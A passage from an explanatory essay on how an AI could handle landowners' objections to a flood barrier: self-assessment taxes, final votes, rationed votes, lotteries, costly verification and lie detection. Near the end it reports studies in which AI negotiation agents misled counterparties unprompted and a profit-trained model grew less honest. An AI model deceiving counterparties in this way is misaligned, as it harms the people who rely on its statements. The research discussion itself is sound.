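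This tax is also seriously flawed as a way to discourage false objections, because it falls on every refusal. If the AI offered each owner $100,000, Ruth, Omar and Lena would all pay the same penalty for saying no, although only Lena's objection would be feigned. DeSantis and colleagues note that in theory the tax guarantees efficiency only if all owners value their land equally, and in that case the AI would have little need to ask them.

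Under self-assessment, nearly every seller overstated, yet groups captured more than twice the gains of the control groups, a significant difference. Plassmann and Tideman's theory can't explain that success, because the sellers didn't behave as it predicts. The chat logs show that most sellers tried to sell above their values without asking for so much that the computer would refuse. The sellers in one group each asked for at least $1 million, but the other sellers who held out wanted an average of only about $42,000 extra, which most projects could cover.

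The sellers could profit by lying together. When one seller declared a higher price, a sale became less likely, and the neighbours' taxes fell. If all four had declared very high prices, they could have kept their land and paid no tax. Participants discussed the tax advantages of collusion in only three of the 30 groups, and only one group realised that it could avoid tax completely. People with more time, or with capable AI advisers, would probably notice this.

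The self-assessment groups also differed from the control groups in more than the tax. They faced a computer instead of a human buyer and lost nothing to delay, and delay alone accounted for 47% of the difference in gains. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2022), in *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain*, used a closer control, in which sellers also declared prices but the declarations didn't affect their taxes. Both the original self-assessment tax and a simpler flat tax increased sales and gains, but these effects were either statistically insignificant or short-lived. The earlier success therefore probably came more from replacing a long negotiation with a single binding price than from the tax.

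An AI could use a single binding price without the tax, but the owners would still have to give up the right to refuse. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018), in *Land Assembly with Taxes, Not Takings*, suggest that self-assessment may be unpopular for that reason.

### Wealth and principle

Money is a poor measure of how much people care. Suppose two families would be equally unhappy to lose their homes. The poorer family might accept $80,000 because it would clear their debts, while the richer family might want $500,000. An AI that chose the route with the lowest total cost would send the barrier through the poorer family's home, even if both families answered honestly. The standard theory behind these mechanisms assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, so it treats the richer family as having more at stake.

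Rules that charge people for keeping their property make this worse. *Optimal Coercion in Property Assembly* (Zakharenko, 2019) raises the objection that a home's value is often sentimental, so a low-income family with a long attachment to its home is likely to lose it. Under self-assessment, Ruth would need $50,000 a year to be sure of keeping her orchard. Under Concordance, an owner might need $600,000 to stop the barrier. In both cases, someone who cares enough to object may be unable to pay.

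Zakharenko proposes a rule for selling buildings that need replacing in post-Soviet cities, where hundreds of people may own flats in one building. Each owner announces what their flat is worth to them and can change the figure at any time. The government combines the figures into one price for the building and waits for a buyer who will pay it. No money changes hands unless the building is sold. If it is, all of the buyer's money goes to the owners, each of whom is guaranteed a minimum. As the number of owners grows, the result approaches the best possible outcome for them as a group.

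An owner on a low income can therefore declare a high value for a home without paying to do so. But once a buyer accepts the price, the government can force everyone to sell, and some owners may receive less than the value they declared. Zakharenko's rule still adds up values in money, so a richer owner's attachment can count for more.

An objection of principle is harder to handle. An owner with a family graveyard might believe that nobody has the right to dig it up for any sum, and he may be more opposed once someone offers money. He has no true cost in the usual sense. If the AI treats his cost as infinite, he outweighs everyone else in any calculation that adds up costs, but if it chooses a finite number, it replaces his view with its own.

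Payments don't have to put a price on the principle of an owner with a graveyard if he keeps a real veto. Under the Strong Pareto mechanism, he can name a price that nobody would pay, and he owes nothing for refusing. If the offer is final, an owner who would accept the money gains nothing by copying his refusal. Payments can then win over willing owners without forcing anyone else to sell. But if the owner with the graveyard refuses, the households the barrier would protect will still flood.

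## Rules that discourage false objections without payments

An AI can't always pay people for their agreement. It may have no money, or people may care about something they won't sell, like a family graveyard. It then has to discourage false objections through the voting rule itself, and a well-known theorem limits what voting rules can do.

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that any rule that picks one winner from three or more options without using chance has one of two flaws, provided that voters may rank the options in any order and each option wins under some set of rankings. Either the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem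 among the classic impossibility results. The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, so honest voting can be safe in a yes-or-no vote on a fixed proposal.

A series of yes-or-no votes can bring the problem back, because the whole procedure can have more than two outcomes. Suppose the AI first proposes a wall through the gardens. If anyone vetoes that, it proposes a wall behind them, and if anyone vetoes that too, it builds nothing. Lena likes the wall behind the gardens best, then the wall through them, then no wall. If she expects her neighbours to accept either wall, she should veto the first, even though she prefers it to no wall.

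### One final vote

The AI can limit the choice to two options again by holding a single vote and committing never to reopen it. It first consults the owners and can revise its plan any number of times. Then it puts one proposal to the vote, and if anyone objects, the status quo continues for good. If Lena votes "no" under this rule, she loses the barrier and gains nothing, so she has no reason to feign an objection. The AI doesn't have to judge anyone's motives when it counts the votes.

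The AI may still have to judge objections when it drafts the proposal. The consultation and the vote together can lead to many different walls, so the theorem applies to the whole process. During the consultation, Lena can warn that she will veto any wall through her garden. The AI might move the wall to avoid a veto, although she would have voted for the original plan. If it ignores all such warnings, it will also ignore Ruth's, and Ruth will veto the plan as she warned.

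The final vote works only if people believe it is final. Suppose the AI offers $100,000 and an owner expects everyone else to sign. If she thinks refusing might bring an offer of $300,000, she weighs a certain gain against a chance of a larger one.

| True cost | Gain from accepting $100,000 | Gain from a later $300,000 | Refuses if the chance of the later offer exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| –$20,000 (Lena) | $120,000 | $320,000 | 37.5% |
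| $60,000 | $40,000 | $240,000 | 17% |
| $95,000 | $5,000 | $205,000 | 2.4% |

Lena has a lot to lose, so moderate doubt about the AI's commitment wouldn't tempt her to feign an objection. But an owner who barely gains from the deal would feign one unless she was almost certain that the AI would keep its word.

If the AI keeps its promise that a vote is final, the town will sometimes lose a barrier that a small change would have saved. Suppose that nine owners accept the final proposal and Ruth refuses, but she would agree if the AI moved the wall three metres to spare her oldest trees. The change would cost $30,000, and the barrier would create a gain of more than $1 million. An AI that weighed only this case would reopen the vote. But Lena could then ask for three metres as well, and after one exception nobody would believe that the next vote was final. An AI that holds thousands of votes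 has more to lose from a broken promise than a negotiator with a single project, which gives it some reason to hold firm. The town could also prevent the AI from reopening the vote, for example by letting the money lapse after a failed vote, but this carries the same risk of losing the barrier.

The AI can reduce this risk by writing the flexibility into the proposal. If every owner may shift the wall by up to three metres on their own land, Ruth can save her trees without objecting. Lena can use the same right, but she gains nothing by pretending to oppose the wall. This works for changes the AI thinks of in advance, and the consultation is a good way to find them.

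Even if the vote on one project is final, the owners will vote on later ones. Lena gives up $120,000 if she blocks the barrier. If the AI concluded that she was hard to please and offered her $50,000 more on each later project, she would be ahead after three of them. The AI can remove this motive by ignoring past votes when it makes new offers. A secret ballot would make it easier for the owners to believe that the AI will do so, because it would learn only that somebody had refused. But it would also know less about who needs more protection, and the next proposal might threaten Ruth's orchard again.

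### Rationed objections

Repeated votes can also help, because the AI can limit how often each person objects. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) start with two people choosing between two options, each of whom may care strongly or weakly. If they disagree, the person who cares more should win, but if the AI asks how much they care, both will answer "strongly". If they face two such decisions, the AI can instead ask each person which one matters more. Claiming to care more about one means admitting to caring less about the other, so they have a reason to answer honestly.

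The general version limits how many strong objections each person can raise. Suppose the AI knows that Lena cares strongly about one issue in ten. Over a hundred decisions, it lets her raise ten strong objections. If a project she mildly dislikes would cost her $1,000 and one she strongly dislikes would cost her $30,000, overstating a mild objection saves her $1,000 but leaves her unable to block a $30,000 loss.

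If Lena feigns an objection, she also has one fewer to use for a real one, but feigning could still benefit her if it won a concession worth more than $30,000. Rationing therefore limits extortion but doesn't always prevent it. The AI has to count an objection when Lena raises it, even if she later withdraws it. Otherwise she could object, collect a concession, withdraw and use the same objection again.

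Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach those the AI would choose if it knew everyone's preferences. People do best by being as honest as their rations allow, and groups gain almost nothing by lying together. The rule works without payments and without comparing one person's feelings with another's. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) found that the original definition of "as honest as possible" was slightly too strict, but that the theorem holds with a looser one.

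The proof assumes that the decisions are similar, that each person's preferences on one decision are independent of their preferences on the others and of other people's preferences, and that the AI knows how often each person feels strongly. With more than two people, the rule also checks for groups whose reports match more closely than chance would explain, and replaces those reports with random ones. It could therefore treat neighbours along a river as colluding when they honestly share the same fears.

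Even when the assumptions hold, a ration rarely matches the number of objections a person needs. If Lena gets ten objections for a hundred decisions and has a 10% chance of caring strongly about each one, there is a 45% chance that she will care strongly about fewer than ten and have objections to spare, and a 42% chance that she will care strongly about more than ten and run out. The AI could reduce the risk of running out to about 1% by giving her 17 objections, but she would then have about seven to spare on average. The mismatch matters less over a longer series. With 10,000 decisions, an allowance 7% above the average number she needs would keep the risk at about 1%.

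A ration is incompatible with a veto on each decision, because Lena's eleventh objection doesn't count even if it is sincere. Jackson and Sonnenschein do allow a veto on the whole package. After everyone has reported, each person sees the outcomes and can reject all of them, which leaves the status quo in place on every issue. They point out that their result can fail if people may instead opt out of individual decisions, since someone could lie in some reports and then refuse only the outcomes that were bad for them.

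A package is much easier to accept than a single project. In the earlier example where four votes out of ten were enough to build the barrier, about half the owners would have vetoed the rule once they knew their costs. If they faced a hundred such projects with independent costs, each owner would gain about $5.4 million on average, and only about one in 20,000 would end up worse off. But the package, too, has to be a final offer, because an owner who could reopen it could hold up a hundred projects at once.

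In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposed a simpler kind of rationing for committees that meet regularly. Members can save their votes for later meetings, and the majority of votes cast decides each issue. The AI doesn't need to know how often anyone feels strongly, because it gives everyone the same number of votes. If Ruth saves her votes from nine meetings, she can cast ten at the next one and defeat nine neighbours who cast one each. She would lose if one of them had also saved two votes for that meeting, so saving votes improves her chance of protecting the orchard but doesn't guarantee it.

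People seem able to use this rule without working out the complicated ideal strategy. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that laboratory participants cast more votes when they cared more about a decision, though not exactly the theoretically optimal number. The groups' total gains were still very close to the theoretical prediction.

No form of rationing works for a single irreversible choice. If the AI will ask only once, Lena can claim to care as strongly as Ruth does, because objecting uses up nothing she might need later. Rationing also fails near the end of a series, when leftover objections are about to become worthless, and when one decision matters far more than all the others together. People would also most want a veto on these decisions.

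### Replacing the status quo with a lottery

A veto gives people leverage because the status quo continues if they use it. In *Some chance for consensus* (2010), Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons instead use a lottery if consensus fails. Each voter submits two ballots, one naming a possible consensus and the other a fallback, normally the voter's favourite. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, a fallback ballot drawn at random decides.

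Suppose six of the ten owners want a wall through the gardens and four want no wall. All ten value a compromise, a wall behind the gardens, at 80 on a scale where each owner's favourite is worth 100 and the other side's favourite is worth 0.

| Result | Value to the six | Value to the four |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts the compromise | 80 | 80 |
| Someone refuses, and the status quo continues | 0 | 100 |
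| Someone refuses, and a random ballot decides | 60 | 40 |

If the status quo is the fallback, the four get what they want by refusing, so they have no reason to compromise. With the lottery, each side does better by accepting the compromise than by refusing it, so the rule works even if the consensus ballots don't honestly report what people like best.

This rule leaves some reasons to hold out. If everyone prefers either of two compromises to the lottery, an owner can still insist on the one that suits her better. A single owner can also force the lottery on everyone, by mistake or because she enjoys the gamble.

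*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) describes a later method that makes a lone objector less powerful. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 20 means that the voter approves of the option if fewer than 20% of voters don't. Once the AI has worked out who approves of what, it draws one ballot at random and picks the most widely approved of the options that its voter approves. Suppose nine owners rate the compromise at 20 and the tenth rates it at 0. The nine all approve, because only 10% of the voters don't, and the compromise has a 90% chance of winning. The tenth owner can give her own favourite a 10% chance, but she can't rule out the compromise. If every owner rated the compromise above 0, it would be certain to win.

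Both methods remove the veto as well as the leverage it gives. Suppose nine of ten owners most want a wall through Ruth's orchard, and only Ruth opposes it. Under the two-ballot method, refusing a compromise gives her a 90% chance of losing the orchard, so she should accept any deal worth more than 10 to her on the 100-point scale. The nine have no reason to accept anything worth less than 90 to them. The AI could then report unanimous agreement, but Ruth would have agreed out of fear of the lottery. This rule would not satisfy people who wanted the AI to do nothing without their consent.

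Heitzig and Simmons designed their methods to give minorities a share of power and to stop supporters of the status quo from blocking decisions, so they accept lower average satisfaction. They compared ten voting methods in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. On a scale from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for their favourite, average satisfaction was about 61% under the approval-threshold method, 57% under the two-ballot method and 67% under most of the majority methods. Strategic voters gained no clear advantage over those who put in little effort, but the researchers programmed the voters' strategies, and real people might find better ones. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) also reports that members of the majority strongly prefer majority voting, so the groups most able to impose their will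 have the least reason to adopt a lottery.

The lotteries are fair on average over many decisions, but Heitzig and Simmons doubt that people would want them for rare, high-stakes decisions. Under the approval-threshold method, the most likely option had only about a 65% chance of winning on average, so the outcome often depended on the draw. An AI facing an irreversible choice might have to carry out an option that only one person wanted. It could exclude dangerous options from the ballot, but somebody would have to decide which ones were too dangerous.

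### Honest reporting in AI alignment

Researchers who train AI systems on people's preferences have met the same problem. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train a model to favour the kind of answer people chose. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys several papers that treat the people giving feedback as players who may misreport their preferences to influence the model.

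The most relevant results for vetoes come from Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. In their model, an AI repeatedly chooses between two options, and each option has measurable features. A list of weights, *θ*, describes how much a person values each feature. A second list, *ψ*, describes the AI's "impact", which is how much more of each feature its choices produce, on average, than random choices would. The person's welfare is

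*θ* · *ψ*

which means multiplying each weight by the matching impact and adding up the results. For example, suppose that someone gives each protected house a weight of 1 and each lost tree a weight of –2. If the AI's choices protect five more houses than random choices and lose two more trees, her welfare is 5 − 4 = 1.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that people never do worse by voting honestly than by voting dishonestly if the AI settles each choice by a separate vote in which extra support for an option never hurts it. This is because welfare in their model is a sum over separate choices, and a person's vote on one choice does not affect the others. They call such rules "unanimous", meaning only that the AI follows everybody's preferences when those preferences are identical. A majority vote is unanimous in this sense, although it gives nobody a veto.

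Random dictatorship, in which the AI picks a person at random for each choice and does what that person would do, also qualifies. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if people may have any preferences, this is essentially the only rule that uses chance and is both honest and unanimous in this sense. Wojtowicz and colleagues find more rules that qualify because they assume that preferences follow their simple formula. They also prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all the welfare that a better rule would achieve, because it ignores how strongly people feel. If nine people would each gain $10,000 from a project and Ruth would lose $300,000, the project still goes ahead 90% of the time.

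Ordinary training from feedback responds to strength of feeling, so people can gain by exaggerating. In the standard model, someone with a slight preference for one answer might choose it only 60% of the time. If she acts as though her preference were three times as strong, she chooses it 77% of the time and pulls the AI further in her direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that exaggerating more always helps her more. They also describe a remedy by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who base training on the median of people's estimated preferences. This makes honesty approximately safe, since someone already on one side of the median can't move it by exaggerating in that direction.

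The result about separate votes also applies when the AI acts only if everybody votes for the action, so an AI could put thousands of fixed proposals to the vote at once without giving anyone a reason to lie. But the proposals must not affect one another's value, so the rule wouldn't work for the barrier and the pumping station that Lena wants only as a pair. Refusing also must not lead to a better proposal. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that honesty is safe exactly when each person in effect gets their favourite outcome from a menu that their own report can't change. An AI that improves its offer to whoever refuses breaks that condition. Even honest vetoes would block most proposals in a large group.

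*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) also proves that players cannot gain by lying, but in a setting with only two of them. A company and its public take turns filtering a model's outputs, and the model learns from the results over many rounds. If some outputs are ideal for both, only those survive. Otherwise, the company's favourites survive, and the public can only choose among them. Lying doesn't help because the company always gets one of its favourites and the public always gets the best of what the company allows. The public has no veto, and treating it as a single player leaves out the conflicts among individuals that create holdouts.

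An AI could also learn a voting or payment rule by trial and error instead of relying on a proof. An and Du describe how researchers train such rules by searching for profitable lies and penalising the rule for each one they find. The search can miss some lies, so a rule may look safe in training but fail against people who search harder. This weakness is serious if voters have capable AI advisers.

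Wojtowicz and colleagues also study rules that come closer to voluntary participation. The AI maximizes total welfare without letting anyone's welfare fall below a floor, which can be what that person would get under the status quo. They tested this on the recorded preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, using random choices as the baseline. Floors could protect everyone, whereas random dictatorship and ordinary training left some people worse off than the baseline. Most of the loss in total welfare came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with the others'. The AI has to give those people extra weight to keep them above the floor, which gives others a reason to pretend to be in the same position. The proof that honesty is safe doesn't cover these rules, so an AI that used them would need some other way to find out who would really be harmed.

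## Checking whether an objection is sincere

The AI can start by checking the facts behind an objection. If Omar says that the barrier would push groundwater into his cellar, the AI can ask an engineer. If he says that he would lose $20,000 a year in rent, it can ask for his tax returns. Other objections can't be fully checked. Deeds and photographs can confirm that Ruth's grandparents planted the orchard, but not that she would need $300,000 to make up for losing it.

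### Paying to check a claim

Checks cost money, so the AI has to decide which claims are worth checking. Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, found the best rule for a decision-maker who must choose between a new policy and the status quo, can't pay anybody, and can learn the truth about any claim at a known cost. They had in mind decisions that depend on hard facts, such as the European Commission's reviews of company mergers, in which firms must be able to prove the savings they claim. The rule has four steps:

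1. Everyone votes for or against the policy. A plain vote has a default weight.
2. A voter can instead claim a specific gain or loss. The claim counts for its full size minus the cost of checking it.
3. The policy goes ahead if the weights in favour add up to more than the weights against.
4. The decision-maker checks a claim only if it is decisive, which means that a plain vote from the same person would have led to the opposite decision.

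If a check exposes a lie, the decision goes against the liar.

Suppose the AI wants to build a pumping station next to Omar's workshop. Four neighbours cast plain votes in favour, and Omar casts a plain "no". In units of $10,000, each vote in favour counts as +2, Omar's "no" counts as –2, and checking a claim costs 1.

| Omar's report | Counts as | Total | Decision | Does the AI check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
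| Plain "no" | –2 | +6 | build | no |
| Loss of 8 | –7 | +1 | build | no |
| Loss of 12 | –11 | –3 | don't build | yes |

If Omar's loss is 8, he gains nothing by claiming 12. The false claim would block the station if accepted, so the AI would check it, find a loss of 8 and build the station anyway. Telling the truth would have led to the same decision, so the AI doesn't need a harsher penalty to keep him honest.

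The rule deliberately allows some wrong decisions. Suppose Omar's loss is 8.5 and each neighbour really gains 2. The station would do 0.5 more harm than good, but the AI builds it because the rule counts Omar's honest claim as only 7.5. Checking the claim would cost 1, which is more than the 0.5 saved by getting the decision right.

Under a unanimity rule, Omar could stop the station in every row of the table. Erlanson and Kleiner's rule replaces that veto by having the AI weigh his objection against his neighbours' support, so he can prove a loss of $80,000 and still have to live with the pumps. If an AI kept the veto, checking only decisive claims would barely reduce the number of checks, because a lone objection is always decisive.

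The rule also does not address objections like Lena's. Erlanson and Kleiner assume that nobody who wants the policy has a reason to oppose it, because opposing it would bring them neither money nor a better proposal. In their model, people may overstate an objection but never feign one. If the AI began to compensate people for their losses, Lena would have a reason to invent losses.

### Why a plain "no" needs some weight

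Someone who would lose almost nothing gets the same default weight as someone who would lose a moderate amount, because people with weak objections have the most to gain by exaggerating. If a plain "no" counted for nothing, nearly every successful objection would be decisive, and the AI would have to check them all. When plain votes carry more weight, fewer claims change the decision, so the AI has fewer to check.

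For a decision that affects two people, Erlanson and Kleiner worked out how large the default weight should be. An objector's average loss should equal the average weight that the AI gives to objections. If a loss is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *L*, and a check costs *c*, this condition gives a default weight of

√(2*Lc*) − *c*

Suppose losses range up to $200,000. If a check costs $1,000, a plain "no" should count as a loss of $19,000. If a check costs $16,000, it should count as a loss of $64,000. If a check costs $100,000, it should count as the average loss, $100,000, and nobody gains influence by making a specific claim. The more a check costs, the more the best rule resembles an ordinary vote, in which Ruth's loss counts for no more than anyone else's.

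### Lying together and failed checks

Under this rule, each person can safely be honest only if the others are honest. Suppose a second neighbour also opposes the pumping station, and she and Omar would each lose only 2. If both claim a loss of 12, the total is 8 − 11 − 11 = −14. Replacing either claim with a plain "no" would still leave a total of −5, so neither claim is decisive. The AI therefore checks neither, and the two lies stop a station that was worth building.

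The AI must also keep paying for checks that it expects to confirm honest claims, because people could safely exaggerate if it stopped. If the rule works, the checks will look like a waste of money, since they will never catch anyone.

So far, a check always reveals the truth. Erlanson and Kleiner also consider checks that sometimes fail and simply repeat whatever the person claimed. If a check works with probability *p*, and a plain "no" stops the policy with probability *q*, then even the largest claim can't be allowed to stop it with a probability above

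*q*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose that checks catch three lies in four and that a plain "no" succeeds 10% of the time. Large claims can then succeed at most 40% of the time. If they succeeded more often, people with small losses would do better to lie about them than to give a plain "no", because a quarter of their lies would survive even if the AI checked every one. Ruth could honestly have the largest claim in the town and still lose the orchard 60% of the time.

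The limit doesn't matter when supporters and opponents are evenly matched, because a plain vote already succeeds at least half the time and checks that work more than half the time are good enough. But someone who objects to a popular project is in a much weaker position. The AI also has to check some claims that aren't decisive. If it checked only decisive claims, a liar who was caught would just get the decision that honesty would have produced. Everyone would then exaggerate, since they might escape detection and would have nothing to lose.

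Finally, a feigned objection can rest on a true claim. Lena can say that the wall will shade her garden, and an architect can confirm it, even though she wants the AI to build it. To detect the pretense, the AI would have to find out what she wants.

### Detecting lies about what people want

To automate lie detection, researchers usually collect statements they believe to be honest or dishonest and train a model to tell them apart by their wording. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of this work. The average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Older methods, in which trained people score a statement for features such as sensory detail, reach about 70%.

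More advanced software has helped little. Large language models did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical models, although researchers mostly gave the language models instructions without training them for the task. Smaller language models trained on examples did 3.5 points better than the statistical models. The review's searches ended in March 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

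An AI would probably judge the owners' objections less accurately than the 74.4% figure suggests. Only 36 of the reports, about 12%, used statements that the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. In many of the others, researchers told people to lie and trusted them to do it. Fewer than a quarter of the models were tested on a separate set of data, and those were about five points less accurate. Loconte and colleagues found that the most common subject was fake reviews, which appeared in 42% of the reports. Learning to detect a fake hotel review may not help a model judge whether an owner's refusal to sell land is sincere.

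Language models do much worse when they judge people without such training. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, for statements about how people felt about their friends. Of the subjects tested, this is the closest to an objection about values, and the model judged most of the statements true. When people were interrogated about cheating, it classified more than three-quarters of them as liars. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one of the studies it correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. In another, with a realistic mix of honest and dishonest people, its accuracy was 15.9%, on interviews that human judges get right more than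 70% of the time.

Newer models than Gemini 1.5 Flash have not done much better. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave 700 written statements to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with academic work on one of seven theories of deception. Across 39,200 judgements, the average accuracy was 54.6%, and supplying the academic work did not improve it. The choice of theory mainly changed how suspicious the models were. They believed 32% of the statements with one theory and 88% with another. An AI could therefore become tougher or more trusting towards objectors without getting better at distinguishing sincere objections from feigned ones.

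*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tested whether detectors could identify people arguing for things they didn't believe. Participants wrote in favour of a given statement and reported what they thought of it. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. Lena's position is similar because she must argue for a view she doesn't hold and can use true facts to do it. Every type of detector scored close to chance, in both German and English. Larger language models did no better than smaller ones, and they tended to classify whatever they read as sincere.

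The same detectors did well on an older collection of honest and dishonest opinions on controversial topics, where the best scored almost 0.8 and guessing would score about 0.5. This exception is important because such opinions are closer to values than beliefs about facts are. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned quirks of that collection, since the signs of lying differed from one collection to the next. Even if the success was real, to train a detector the AI would need many objections to projects like the barrier that it already knew to be honest or feigned. It has no such examples, and it can't create them without already being able to tell honest objections from feigned ones.

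### What 75% accuracy would mean for the owners

Suppose the AI could judge both sincere and strategic objections with 75% accuracy, and that it receives 1,000 objections, of which 100 are strategic. It would correctly flag 75 of the strategic objections, but it would also flag 225 of the 900 sincere ones. Three in four of the 300 flagged objections would therefore be sincere.

The table compares this with a detector that correctly identifies 54.6% of lies and 54.6% of truths, and with one that has the unequal accuracy rates for lies and truths that Higley reports.

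| Accuracy | Strategic objections flagged, out of 100 | Sincere objections flagged, out of 900 | Sincere share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on both lies and truths | 75 | 225 | 75% |
| 54.6% on both | 55 | 409 | 88% |
| 85.8% on lies, 19.5% on truths | 86 | 725 | 89% |

If the AI flagged objections at random, 90% of those it flagged would be sincere, so the last two detectors are almost useless. An AI that believed everybody would be right 90% of the time. Loconte and colleagues found in their review that when nine statements in ten were of the same kind, the average model was right about 84% of the time, which is worse than always giving the more common answer.

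The detector would need an accuracy of almost 99% for nine out of ten flagged objections to be strategic. A lower accuracy would be enough if strategic objections were more common. In Winn and McCarter's land experiment, 23% of the sellers who refused an offer had turned down a profitable one. At that rate, a detector with 75% accuracy would still flag slightly more sincere sellers than strategic ones. Rules that discourage false objections, such as a believable final offer, make this problem worse because a larger share of the remaining objections are sincere.

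A veto makes errors even more costly. Suppose ten owners object and all ten are feigning. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all ten is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 5.6%

and a single objection that it misses is enough to block the barrier. If all ten are sincere, there is a 94% chance that it wrongly accuses at least one of them. A detector that makes the same mistake about similar people would have different odds, but it would then tend to fail whole groups of neighbours at once.

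The AI could use a weak detector to decide whom to ask for more evidence, without treating its result as proof. In the example of 1,000 objections, a flag raises the chance that an objection is strategic from 10% to 25%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 4%. That might help the AI spend a limited budget for checks, but it would also mean investigating 225 honest people along with 75 dishonest ones. For objections about values, the AI may have no further evidence to ask for.

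Giving a person the final say doesn't seem to help. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, with verdicts that supposedly came from a lie-detecting AI. Participants relied more on the verdicts when they believed the AI was 89% accurate than when they believed it was 54% accurate. But the more confident a verdict was, the less they followed it, especially when it accused the writer of lying. Their judgements were at best as accurate as the AI's verdicts. A town official who reviewed the AI's accusations might spare some honest owners, but would also excuse some the AI had correctly accused.

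### When another AI writes the objection

Owners might not write their own objections. If Ruth and Lena both ask an AI to negotiate for them, the town's AI will receive two fluent letters with no trace of Lena's discomfort at lying. Loconte and colleagues excluded lies by language models from their review, so its average accuracy doesn't measure how well lies in such letters can be detected.

Current models readily mislead the other side when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AI agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each agent had a private limit, the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. The five models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also rated the agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant keeping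 quiet without misleading anyone. When one agent knew both limits and the other knew only its own, the better-informed agent averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one exchange, a seller claimed its lowest price was about a dollar higher than it really was.

Nobody had told the agents to lie, and lying didn't help them much. The better-informed agents usually got the smaller share of the gain because they made concessions to a counterpart who had opened with an extreme demand. But when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model to make as much money as possible, it got better prices and became less honest. Owners would presumably want the delegate that makes them the most money, so competition among delegates could have the same effect as this training.

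The judge in this experiment could easily recognise misleading claims because it knew both agents' true limits. The town's AI would see only the letters, so it would be closer to the position of the agents who didn't know the other side's limit. Those agents tended to be slightly too trusting.

Other experiments tested how well AI agents can work out what the other side is hiding. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models bargained with a computer program that had a hidden price limit, a hidden level of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. After each round, the models estimated all three. For every leading model, the estimates were no more accurate after ten rounds than at the start, and some got worse. The largest errors were about stance. These results suggest that an AI may struggle to tell whether an owner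 is desperate or merely bargaining hard.

The models also did worse when the program's messages gave real clues to its stance. Friendly messages led them to concede too much, and hostile ones made their bargaining erratic. If the town's AI reacted the same way, a delegate could influence it through tone alone.

Even an AI that knows what the other side wants may not use that knowledge well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities before they negotiated the sale of a car. The agents described those priorities correctly in their private reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals. When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained and the seller lost, because the seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted. This tendency is less of a failing in an AI that is trying to find terms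 everyone can accept than in one that is trying to get the best deal for itself.

AI delegates sometimes reveal the truth about the people they represent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply contracts in which only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. Buyers with high demand had a reason to pretend it was low so that the supplier would ask for less money, much as an owner with a low true cost has a reason to pretend it is high. But they imitated low-demand buyers at an average rate of only 13.8% per negotiation, compared with 1.3% for the reverse. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 78 units on average and those with low demand for 42. Their opening offers therefore revealed much of what they were supposed to hide, though training for profit might soon change that.

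A delegate can also object, or agree, by mistake. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off, although it had the information about what the goods were worth to it. In one negotiation between two copies of the model, a safeguard blocked a price $13.60 above what the goods were worth to the buyer. A letter from Ruth's delegate accepting $100,000 might therefore be a mistake rather than an honest or strategic answer, and the town's AI would have to confirm it with Ruth.

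The town could require owners to use delegates that an independent body had tested for honesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest outside checks of this kind. The checks would stop a delegate from inventing a higher price than its owner had named, but Omar could still tell his delegate that he needs $300,000, and the delegate would honestly repeat it.

### Offering money as a test

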